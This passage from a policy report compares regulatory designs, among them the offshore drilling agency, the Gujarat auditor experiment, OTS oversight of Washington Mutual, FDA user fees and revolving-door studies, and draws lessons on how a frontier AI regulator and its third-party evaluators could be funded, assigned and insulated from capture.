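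The authority has been much stricter than NISA. Only 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident were running again by the end of 2024. In 2021 the authority banned TEPCO from running its largest plant because of security failures, and kept the ban for more than two and a half years. In 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because it could not rule out an active fault under the site at Tsuruga.

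The authority still has ties to the industry ministry. In 2022 officials from the two bodies privately discussed changing the age limits for reactors before the authority's commissioners took up the issue. The commissioners approved the change by four votes to one in February 2023. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwata, objected that no new scientific finding justified it. Japan's reform went further than the American one of 1974, because it changed the regulator's powers and its staff's careers as well as its place in government. It also followed a catastrophe that turned much of the public against nuclear power, so it is hard to say how much of the new strictness came from the reform's design.

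### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their revenue and policed the safety of their drilling. Interior Secretary James Watt created it in 1982. Christopher Carrigan explains in *Reform in Real Time* that the main purpose was to fix revenue collection, after a commission found that the government was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Hardly anyone objected to putting safety in the same agency, and Congress's auditors wanted to consolidate further. The Chemical Safety Board puts more weight on Watt's desire to expand drilling. Revenue from Gulf leases later became the Treasury's second-largest source of income.

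The MMS had trouble learning what the companies knew. In 2003 it proposed that they report many more minor incidents, including gas leaks that could have led to an explosion. Industry groups called the proposal burdensome. The final rule of 2006 covered only leaks that shut down equipment or a process. The Chemical Safety Board found that companies then reported at most 17 such leaks a year in the six years it checked. Companies also did not have to report every "kick", an unplanned flow of fluid into a well that can lead to a blowout. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, counted 7 kicks in its North American wells in 2006 and 19 in 2009.

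The Deepwater Horizon exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that a national commission concluded the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the MMS split into three bodies, for revenue, leasing and safety.

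Carrigan doubts that the mix of duties explains the failure, because the revenue staff worked in Colorado and had little to do with the drilling staff near the Gulf. A scandal that broke in 2008 was in a revenue group of about 50 people. Employees there had accepted gifts from oil companies, and two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. But a separate investigation in 2010 found that drilling inspectors in Louisiana had also accepted gifts.

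Carrigan considers political pressure a better explanation. Offshore regulation was a substantial topic at 22 congressional hearings with MMS witnesses between 1982 and 1995, but at only one between 1996 and 2009, and that one was mainly about drilling on land. In early 2010, Americans who put economic growth ahead of the environment outnumbered those who did the reverse by 15 percentage points. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". A separate safety agency would have answered to the same president and Congress.

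Splitting the MMS into separate leasing and safety bureaus changed less than it seemed to. The two bureaus kept the same computer system and shared an office in New Orleans. Officials identified 49 ways the bureaus depended on each other and preserved those links. One official said staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle questions. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the head of the safety bureau still reported to the same assistant secretary as the head of the MMS had. Within two years, members of Congress were pressing the safety bureau to approve drilling permits faster.

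The safety bureau was also slow to improve. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) that the bureau still used investigation policies from before the disaster. In 2015 the bureau had put its environmental compliance staff back under regional managers, undoing a reform meant to protect them from pressure to favour drilling. Interior carried out all of GAO's recommendations over the next several years.

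The rules changed more than the organisation did. Companies had to test blowout-prevention equipment more thoroughly and adopt formal safety management systems, which had been voluntary. The Interior Department issued both rules in October 2010, a year before the separate safety bureau existed. The Obama administration also asked Congress to increase the budget by 36 per cent, partly to pay for the reorganisation. Better rules and more inspectors did not require a separate agency, although the demand for reform may have helped produce all three.

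### The 2026 merger

On 10 July 2026 the Trump administration recombined leasing and safety in a new Marine Minerals Administration, leaving revenue collection separate. The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, argues that companies' operational failures, rather than the structure of the MMS, were the main cause of the 2010 disaster, and that having two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems. The order keeps the existing safety regulations in force and requires the new director to report within a year on improvements to inspections. It also says the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance and critical minerals priorities".

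The claim about causes is a weak reason for the merger. Industrial accidents usually result from companies' mistakes, which a safety regulator exists to catch. The claim about duplication is stronger, because the two bureaus already worked closely together.

*Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Rep. Jared Huffman's office, 2026) reports that four Democrats asked Congress's auditors to investigate the plan to merge two offshore bureaus. The lead investigator of the national commission called the plan "exceedingly reckless", but Walter Cruickshank, a former offshore regulator, thought the new agency could still focus on safety if the government designed it well. The administration has also proposed cutting the bureaus' combined staff by 20 per cent, although Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says he wants more inspectors.

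Within a week the new agency had published a proposal to lease areas of the seabed for mining, according to Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale*. In August, Interior proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling. Anchondo (2026) notes in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* that this was the administration's second attempt. The first came in Trump's previous term, before the merger, so having a separate safety bureau did not prevent it.

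### Carrigan's comparison and the selection problem

The AEC, NISA and the MMS are famous because things went wrong. Suppose a country has 100 safety regulators, 70 of them also promote their industries, and every regulator faces the same 2 per cent chance of a disaster each year. On average, 70 per cent of disasters will happen under a dual mandate, even though the mandate makes no difference. To learn whether a dual mandate makes disasters more likely, one has to compare how often they happen under each kind of regulator.

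Some regulators without a dual mandate have also failed. Congress moved mine safety from the Interior Department to the Labor Department in 1977 because Interior wanted to maximise production, and the Chemical Safety Board recommends that reform as a model. But in 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote aviation in 1996, but two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft still crashed in 2018 and 2019.

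A combined regulator can improve, as Norway's did. After a platform capsized in 1980, killing 123 people, the Norwegian petroleum directorate made companies responsible for finding and controlling their own risks. The directorate managed both the country's oil resources and safety until 2004, but it answered to a separate ministry for each.

In his dissertation, *Structured to Fail?* (2012), Carrigan made a broader comparison using scores that the White House budget office had given to federal programmes. He found that regulators with major non-regulatory duties met their goals less well on average. This supports the usual criticism of dual mandates, although agencies with several duties may also have harder ones. The scores reflect routine performance better than they reflect success in preventing rare disasters, since a programme can meet its yearly targets and still miss a fault that could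 cause a disaster.

Carrigan also found that combining duties is sometimes better than dividing them. Offshore officials use the same geological studies to decide what to lease and to check whether drilling is safe. Separating the groups makes each one's goals clearer but makes it harder for them to share what they know. In a later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, he reports that combining duties usually harms a programme most when the agency's other duty conflicts with the programme's targets. So the decision to combine two jobs should depend on how much they conflict and how much their staff need to share knowledge.

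A long period without accidents is weak evidence that a split worked. Suppose a spill like the one in 2010 happens once every 40 years on average. The chance of going the next 16 years without another is about 67 per cent if nothing improves, and about 82 per cent if reform halves the risk. The absence of a second such spill is therefore weak evidence that dividing the MMS worked or that officials can now safely reverse the division.

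### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Supporters of a separate AI regulator often cite the Atomic Energy Commission. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The differences commonly noted in these works are that AI is software rather than a physical material, that it changes much faster, that private companies lead its development and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

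The difference between nuclear power and AI that matters most for dual mandates is who has the expertise. The US Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories did much of the research on reactor safety, and their engineers could challenge the commission's rules with their own test results. The developers of frontier AI know the most about it. Separating an AI regulator from the body that promotes the industry would remove one source of pressure but would not give the regulator any expertise. Japan's experience suggests that a regulator without expertise may let the firms it oversees write its reasoning.

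Promoting AI also differs from promoting nuclear power. Nuclear companies depended on government for research, fuel and limits on their liability, so the AEC's promotional work helped to create the industry. AI developers have already raised enormous sums privately. They mostly want government to help them get electricity and access to foreign markets, and to leave them free of restrictions. The president and Congress can press for all of these wherever in government the regulator is placed.

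A reactor stays in one place for decades, and a regulator can order changes after it opens. Japan's new authority could still make operators strengthen plants that its predecessor, NISA, had approved too easily. An AI regulator cannot recall a model once people have copied its weights, so approving an unsafe model for the sake of growth may be a permanent mistake. Pressure to approve is therefore more dangerous for AI than it was for reactors.

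### Putting an AI regulator in the Commerce Department

CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI models, already has something close to a dual mandate. When the department renamed the centre in June 2025, it told it to test AI models for security risks and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The department also runs a programme to sell American AI abroad. A Commerce Secretary who halted a leading model might be stopping a product his own staff were helping to export.

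By Carrigan's reasoning, the case for combining promotion and safety is weaker here than it was for offshore drilling. The people who promote AI exports do not need to know how a model performed in a test for biological weapons, and telling them would create a security risk. The department's export control officials do need to know what models can do, but a written agreement could give them that information without a shared boss. Separating the jobs would therefore lose little, and it would avoid a direct conflict between approving sales and stopping releases.

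Moving the regulator elsewhere might not avoid the conflict. The Energy Department, which a 2025 bill proposed for the role, inherited the AEC's promotional work, and it now supports AI research and the power supply for data centres. A new agency would not have these duties, but it would have to hire the kind of staff CAISI already has. It would also answer to a president who may want AI to grow as fast as possible.

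If Congress keeps the regulator in Commerce for speed, it can still separate safety decisions from promotion. The statute could give the head of the regulator a separate budget and the authority to stop a model, with no duty to promote AI. The Secretary could overrule a safety finding only in writing, with reasons that go to Congress at once and to the public after officials remove dangerous details. Congress took a similar step in 1957, when it made the AEC's safety advisers publish their reports. Congress would also be wise to copy Japan's limit on staff returning to the ministry that promotes the industry, because an evaluator who expects to work in export promotion next has a reason to avoid offending the people who run it.

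## Who pays the inspector and who chooses the inspector

A safety regulator with no duty to promote an industry can still depend on that industry for its income. If firms may also choose their inspector, an inspector who reports honestly can lose a customer. The clearest evidence of how much this matters comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state in western India, where four economists worked with the pollution regulator to change how factories got their auditors.

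### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat required yearly audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. Other rules were supposed to keep auditors honest. Each audit team needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, an audit firm could serve the same factory for only three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

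Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that these safeguards largely failed. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, would have cost about 40,000. Auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. At factories under the old rules, they reported that 7 per cent of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, while independent engineers who measured the same factories found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures lay just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the engineers'.

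The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old rules. For the others, Duflo and colleagues made four changes:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat fee of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
3. They sent engineers, unannounced, to recheck a random 20 per cent of the readings.
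4. In the second year they kept the average fee the same but tied it to accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from recruiting better auditors.

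About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because they discharged cleaner water. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because factories expected the regulator to act on honest reports mainly when pollution was far above the limit. The regulator seldom threatened to close a factory that was slightly over the limit, but when pollution exceeded ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases.

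Because every factory in the new system got all the changes, the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. The accuracy bonus started a year after the rest, and reported pollution in the new system jumped as soon as it began. The bonus therefore probably made auditors more honest, though something else may have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that each change would have been weak alone. Auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings if there were no rechecks, and a reputation for leniency would still have won them customers without random assignment.

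Rechecking reports may not be enough to keep an auditor honest if the developer can dismiss it. Suppose an auditor expects to make a profit of 2 million dollars a year from an AI developer for five years, or 10 million in total. If an unfavourable report raises the chance of dismissal by 40 percentage points, an honest unfavourable report would cost the auditor 4 million on average. If the government rechecks 20 per cent of reports and always spots a false one, the penalty for a false report would have to exceed 20 million dollars to outweigh the lost business, since 20 per cent of 20 million is 4 million. If the developer cannot dismiss the auditor, the 4 million loss disappears and a much smaller penalty is enough.

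The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the rechecking engineers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so they did not test whether a levy on the factories would have worked as well or survived the factories' lobbying.

### State and federal examiners of the same American banks

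Government inspectors can be lenient too, but it is hard to measure how lenient. If weak banks choose a supervisor they expect to be soft, that supervisor will have more failures than others even if it is just as strict. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by using a rule that neither the banks nor the supervisors controlled. Under a 1994 law, federal and state examiners took turns inspecting most state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Both used the same criteria to rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5.

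Between 1996 and 2010, the federal examiners were consistently tougher than state examiners on the same banks. They downgraded banks almost twice as often, and state examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading more often. The difference was largest in the score for a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgement. While federal examiners were in charge, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

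Leniency seems to have done harm. When the past gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider, the bank was 40 per cent more likely to get into severe difficulty later. States with wider gaps also had more bank failures. These are correlations, and some unmeasured weakness in a bank could have caused both the disagreement and the trouble. But if the federal examiners had simply been too harsh, the banks they marked down should not have done worse.

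Fees are one possible reason for the gap. State agencies charged banks fees that rose with a bank's size, whereas the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) did not charge for examinations. State examiners were especially lenient towards large banks, as one would expect if fees mattered. But large banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily afford to change supervisors. Agarwal and colleagues had no data on the fees each bank paid, so they could not separate these explanations.

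Local unemployment was the strongest predictor of leniency. When it rose by one standard deviation, the gap between state and federal ratings widened by about half. State agencies that spent less of their budgets on training were also more lenient. A public inspector may therefore go easy on a firm to protect jobs, even when the firm cannot choose its inspector. An AI regulator would face similar pressure if politicians were counting on AI investment to end a recession.

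Taking turns also weakened supervision, since a strict inspector who comes every other time does not fully replace one who comes every time. Before the system began, federal and state examiners both oversaw these banks continuously. After the change, the banks' ratings improved and they reported fewer bad loans than similar banks outside the system.

### Washington Mutual and the Office of Thrift Supervision

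A bank in that system could not choose who examined it in a given year, but it could leave the system by changing its charter. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency, supervised savings banks, which mainly make home loans. It depended on fees from these banks, and they could leave in the same way.

Lenders' freedom to switch regulators also brought the OTS new business. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the OTS in 2007. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the official inquiry into the financial crisis, say that one of Countrywide's previous supervisors had been scrutinising its property appraisals more closely and another disliked some of its riskier loans.

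The largest client of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about 300 billion dollars in assets. According to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011), the bank paid the OTS at least 30 million dollars a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) quotes a 2007 email in which the OTS's director called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent".

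*Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011) reports that OTS examiners recorded nearly 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years. But their superiors kept its overall rating satisfactory until early 2008. In March 2008 the OTS asked the bank's board to pass a resolution promising to fix the problems, and the board passed one that dealt only with its short-term need for cash. A second informal agreement followed in September. The bank failed on 25 September, in the largest bank failure in American history.

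The FDIC insured Washington Mutual's deposits, so it had a strong reason to find out what was wrong. Under an agreement between the agencies, it had to show that the bank was very risky before its examiners could go in. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) calls this logic circular, because the FDIC needed access to find out how risky the bank was. The OTS resisted the FDIC's requests, and when it finally allowed more access, it limited the loan files that FDIC examiners could read. A law that gives an AI regulator a second evaluator should therefore give that evaluator its own right of entry, so that the regulator can't keep it out.

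OTS officials who believed that a profitable bank was a safe one might have been just as lenient without the fees. The agency's lead examiner at the bank wrote in 2005 that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" because the bank had not yet suffered real losses. The FDIC, which received no examination fees from the bank, did not challenge the bank's overall rating until 2008 either. But the prospect of losing an eighth of its revenue gave the OTS a reason not to question whether a profitable bank was safe.

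Congress abolished the OTS after the crisis. The law required the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to take over its work in 2011, HousingWire reported. This removed one lenient supervisor, but the Comptroller's office also depends on fees, and banks can still change charters. Agarwal and colleagues mention reports that many small banks moved from federal to state charters after the merger.

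### Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

Credit-rating agencies are private companies that grade how likely a bond is to be repaid. Before 2008, regulators relied on these grades in their own rules. The bank that created a bond usually chose and paid the agency that graded it, so the agencies were in much the same position as the Gujarat auditors.

The Senate subcommittee found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two biggest agencies, earned up to 135,000 dollars for rating a mortgage-backed security and up to 750,000 for a more complex bundle of debts. Their internal emails show that staff delayed tougher criteria to "preserve market share". The agencies later downgraded to junk more than 90 per cent of the mortgage-backed securities they had given their top rating in 2006 and 2007.

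The downgrades alone do not prove that the fees corrupted the ratings. House prices fell across the country, and an honest agency with a bad forecast would have been wrong too. Two comparisons that Duflo and colleagues cite are more persuasive. Strobl and Xia (2011) studied companies rated both by an agency that issuers paid and by one that investors paid. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business. The difference between the teams' judgements also predicted later downgrades.

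The warning that Nguyen and colleagues draw from the rating agencies applies fully to AI evaluators that a developer can choose. It applies less to a single body like FINRA, which also relies on its members' fees, because an unhappy member cannot switch to a rival.

### Drug companies' fees at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is an example of a regulator that industry helps fund but no firm can avoid. A company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new medicine in the United States. Since 1992 it has also had to pay a fee when it applies, now more than $4 million for a typical new drug application. The company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it cannot choose its reviewers.

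The AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* cites a 2022 estimate that industry fees fund 65 per cent of the FDA's work. That figure is about right for the agency's work on human medicines, but fees paid for a little under half of the whole agency, which also oversees food.

Every five years the FDA negotiates with the drug industry over the fees companies pay and what the agency will do with the money, and Congress then writes the fees into law. In return, the FDA promises to review most applications within set times. According to the AI Now Institute, the agency regularly reports to companies on how it has used the fees and whether it has met its deadlines, and it meets with them much more often than with the public. The institute argues that this makes the FDA answerable to the firms it reviews. The companies can bargain together over what the regulator promises, even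 though no single company can threaten to leave.

The fees made the FDA faster, largely because it could hire more reviewers. GAO reported in 2002 that the median time to approve an ordinary new drug had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The evidence on safety is mixed. GAO found that safety problems later led companies to withdraw 3.1 per cent of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees, and 3.5 per cent of those approved in the eight years after. That is about one extra withdrawal for every 270 drugs, which could easily be chance. *The Risk We Bear* (Olson 2008) found that drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious side effects. Other researchers found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline.

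If deadlines caused these problems, the terms attached to the fees did more harm than the fees themselves. Congress could have collected the same fees without deadlines, or imposed the same deadlines on a taxpayer-funded agency.

### Funding, amount, selection and exit

People who argue over whether industry should pay for its regulator often treat four questions as one. Who provides the money matters less than it seems, because drug companies fund much of the FDA's work but cannot dismiss it. Who sets the amount matters because whoever sets it can underfund the regulator or attach conditions to its income. Who selects the inspector matters too. In Gujarat, factories could replace an auditor who told the truth. The fourth question is whether a firm can switch regulators, as firms supervised by the OTS could, because this gives it power over its inspector even if it did not select him.

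The main AI proposals answer these questions very differently:

| Design | Who funds it? | Who sets the amount? | Who selects the inspector? | Can a developer walk away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act | Taxpayers, unless Congress adds a fee | Congress | The government | No |
| Thomas's self-regulatory organisation | Computing providers, through a levy | The law, within a range | The organisation | No |
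| Hadfield and Clark's private regulators | Each developer | The developer and regulator | The developer | Yes, to another licensed regulator |
| California's verification organisations | Each developer that hires one | The developer and organisation, but the fee cannot depend on the result | The developer | Yes, and it need not hire one at all |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company | The company and auditor | The company | Yes, to another auditor |

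Developers cannot choose or dismiss a government agency's inspectors, but they can lobby Congress to cut the agency's budget. Funding the agency through fees would give it some protection, but negotiating those fees with the industry, as the FDA does, would be risky. The drug industry has many companies with different interests. There are only about five frontier AI developers, so the agency would in effect be negotiating with each firm it was about to inspect. Congress could avoid this by setting the fee formula in statute, such as a small percentage of a developer's spending on computing, and keeping the agency's performance goals out of any negotiation.

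Thomas's levy already works much like this, and a developer could not escape his organisation by switching to another body. The standards body that Hassabis proposes would lack that protection during its voluntary stage, because any developer unhappy with a test could stop taking part.

The private testers in the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would be independent of the developers, just as the Gujarat auditors were separate from the factories. That separation is not enough if a developer can choose its tester and refuse to rehire it. If Congress passes either bill, it could have the government assign testers and pay them from a common fund, similar to the reformed system in Gujarat.

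Hadfield and Clark's market keeps the features that the experiment removed. Each private regulator would also depend more on its clients than the OTS did on Washington Mutual, which provided at most 15 per cent of the OTS's revenue. Even if one regulator served all five frontier developers and they paid equal fees, each developer would provide 20 per cent of the regulator's revenue. The threat of the regulator losing its licence would have to be very credible to outweigh this dependence.

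The auditors under the White House accord are in the weakest position. They send their reports to a committee of the client's own board. Even Gujarat's old system was stricter in this respect, because its auditors reported to a regulator that could shut a factory down.

The clearer qualifications Desai wants would help exclude incompetent firms, but Gujarat's auditors were already qualified, and many still filed false reports. Changing auditors every three years did not solve the problem there. California's ban on fees that depend on the result is also too narrow, because a developer does not need to pay extra for a favorable report if it can refuse to rehire an auditor who writes an unfavorable one.

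The six companies that signed the accord could fix much of this without waiting for Congress. Each could pay a fixed sum into a common fund, and CAISI or another outside body could assign the auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn how a client works, as AI auditors surely would. The companies may well resist giving up the right to choose their auditors. When Congress reformed company audits in 2002, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

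Rechecking would be harder to copy for AI. In Gujarat the engineers measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors, usually within a couple of weeks, so a large difference was good evidence of a false report. Two honest teams testing an AI model may disagree because they used different prompts or because the developer changed the model between tests. Until evaluators agree on repeatable tests, docking an auditor's pay for every disagreement would be unfair. CAISI could still recheck simpler claims, such as whether an auditor ran the tests listed in the report and whether the developer's controls were switched on.

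## Whether jobs in industry make regulators lenient

A developer that cannot choose, pay or dismiss its inspector can still offer him a job later. People call the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it oversees the revolving door, and they disagree about how it affects officials' decisions. Researchers have tested three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | How the official behaves | What the records should show |
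|---|---|---|
| Leniency | He goes easy on firms that might hire him | Officials treat their future employers better than other firms |
| Showing skill | He pursues firms hard to show how good he is | Officials who leave for the best jobs were tougher than those who stayed |
| Complex rules | He favours complicated rules, because firms will pay for his knowledge of them | People join regulators, and leave them for industry, when regulation is most intense |

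Whether officials become lenient or tough may depend on what future employers want from them. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) explain that serving officials have a reason to build expertise on hard cases if law firms hire former officials for their expertise, but a reason to avoid making enemies if firms hire them for their influence over old colleagues. Most research on former officials finds that employers value their connections, according to Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026) in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*.

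### Patent examiners

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide on applications that law firms file for inventors, and some examiners later join those firms. A new patent attorney can earn $160,000 a year, compared with roughly $75,000 to $104,000 for an examiner after two years. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links about a million decisions to the examiners who made them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical field, so an examiner can't favour a firm by picking its easiest applications.

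Patent examiners approved a larger share of applications from firms that later hired them than from other firms. The gap was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points, and the average grant rate was 63 per cent. The patents they granted to future employers also received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

Examiners were also more generous, by about 5 points, to other firms in the same postcode as their later employer, which they might also have joined. Admiration for the later employer's work would not explain this. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the patent office were not. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that a shared understanding would produce the same pattern without an explicit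 deal.

### SEC lawyers and bank regulators

The SEC's lawyers seem to behave differently. deHaan and colleagues followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by how much the SEC collected in damages, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

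SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher on all three measures. Damages were 28 per cent higher for lawyers whose future firm was at the 75th percentile for how often it did such work than for those whose firm was at the median. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were each about 7 per cent more likely. This supports the hypothesis that officials want to show skill. But on some measures, enforcement was weaker among lawyers based in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

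The study covers only cases that the SEC filed, because the SEC does not release data on suspects it investigated but never charged. Suppose lawyers who plan to stay file 50 of every 100 possible cases and collect 1 million dollars in each, while lawyers who plan to leave file only 35 but collect 28 per cent more in each. The leavers would look tougher in the study, but they would collect 44.8 million dollars in total instead of 50 million and leave 15 more suspects uncharged.

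Evidence for the complex-rules hypothesis comes from bank regulation. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 35,000 online CVs of current and former staff of American bank regulators. When and where enforcement was intense, more people joined the regulators and more left for private jobs. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, fewer officials should have left when enforcement was intense.

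But the CVs do not show how any individual official treated any bank. Strict enforcement also makes banks want staff who understand the regulator, so they might hire lenient and strict officials alike. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out favours in individual cases, and that enforcement is only a rough guide to how complex the rules are.

### Officials who hold their pay below a threshold

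Studies of officials who have left for industry can confuse cause and effect, because firms may prefer to hire officials who already sympathised with them. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) instead studied officials who were still in government. American law bars senior officials from contacting their old agency on anyone else's behalf for a year after they leave. This cooling-off period applies only to officials whose basic pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021.

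Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied records of 22 million federal employees and found 33 agencies where salaries clustered just below the threshold at which restrictions on later employment apply. They estimate that 49 per cent of regulators in these agencies held their pay down to stay free to take industry jobs, giving up about 7.4 per cent of their pay. At the SEC, the clustering began only after its exemption from the restrictions ended in 2013.

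When the exemption ended, SEC lawyers above the threshold became subject to the restriction and then took more enforcement action, which suggests that the prospect of industry jobs had made them more lenient. This can be reconciled with deHaan and colleagues' finding if lawyers who want to leave bring fewer cases but fight hard in the ones they do bring.

In *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, Duchin and Wang (2024) found instead that senior federal regulators who had moved between government and business enforced rules more strictly than those who had not. In a later summary of this research, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang report that those who had moved also oversaw more rules and more complex ones. They may have made regulation more complex, or agencies may recruit experienced outsiders for the most complicated jobs.

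### Why the studies disagree

The officials in these studies do different work. A generous patent examiner pleases the law firm, whose name appears with his on the cover sheet of each decision, and his supervisor usually approves his work with little scrutiny. A trial lawyer shows his skill in public, and a defence firm may want him because he was a difficult opponent. Leniency is also easier to detect in patents, where researchers have a record of every application, than at the SEC, where a dropped investigation leaves no public record.

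An AI evaluator's job could resemble either. Finding a dangerous capability that a developer's own team missed would impress future employers. But if only his boss and the developer read his report, the evaluator can please the developer by leaving out a doubt, much as a patent examiner can please a law firm. He would have more to gain from being thorough if the regulator published his findings under his name, with dangerous details removed.

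### Cultural capture

Officials may also favour an industry without wanting anything from it. Kwak (2013) argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that regulators before 2008 came to believe that deregulating finance was in the public interest. According to ProMarket, regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, consider to be of higher status, or know socially.

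The effect of industry ties on regulators is hard to measure. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that regulatory decisions have many causes and that good data on officials' social lives is rare. Young, Marple and Heilman, in *Beyond the revolving door*, measured the social distance between financial firms and the SEC, but closeness alone does not show that it changed an official's mind, since the official may agree with the industry because it is right.

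The closest thing to a direct test is *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024), which studied SEC accountants who check companies' financial statements. Some had previously worked for the firm that audited the company under review. Review teams that included such an accountant flagged errors 16 to 19 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for other teams, and asked fewer questions, according to McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*.

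The bias was strongest during the accountants' first three to five years at the SEC and then began to fade. Toynbee says in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that it appeared even when the reviewer had no financial stake or continuing relationship with the firm. Toynbee thinks it faded because the accountants' old professional identity weakened, which fits Kwak's idea of group identity. But some reviewers may have been biased because they hoped to return to their old firms, and others because they trusted an auditor whose methods they knew.

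Cultural capture is a particular danger in AI because many evaluators and developers studied in the same university departments and know each other. A developer's researchers may also have higher status than the officials who test their work. Wei and colleagues suggest ethics reviews and better pay to counter the revolving door, but for cultural capture they only call for more research.

### Moves between AI companies and governments

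Staff already move in both directions between AI companies and government. Jade Leung left OpenAI in 2023 for the British government's AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute. Elizabeth Kelly became the first director of CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in February 2024, left a year later and joined Anthropic in 2025. Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, before he became the White House's science and technology director in March 2025. The Revolving Door Project (2026), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, says he now directs the administration's AI policy. In September 2026 it also published a tracker of AI companies that had hired senior officials from the Biden administration.

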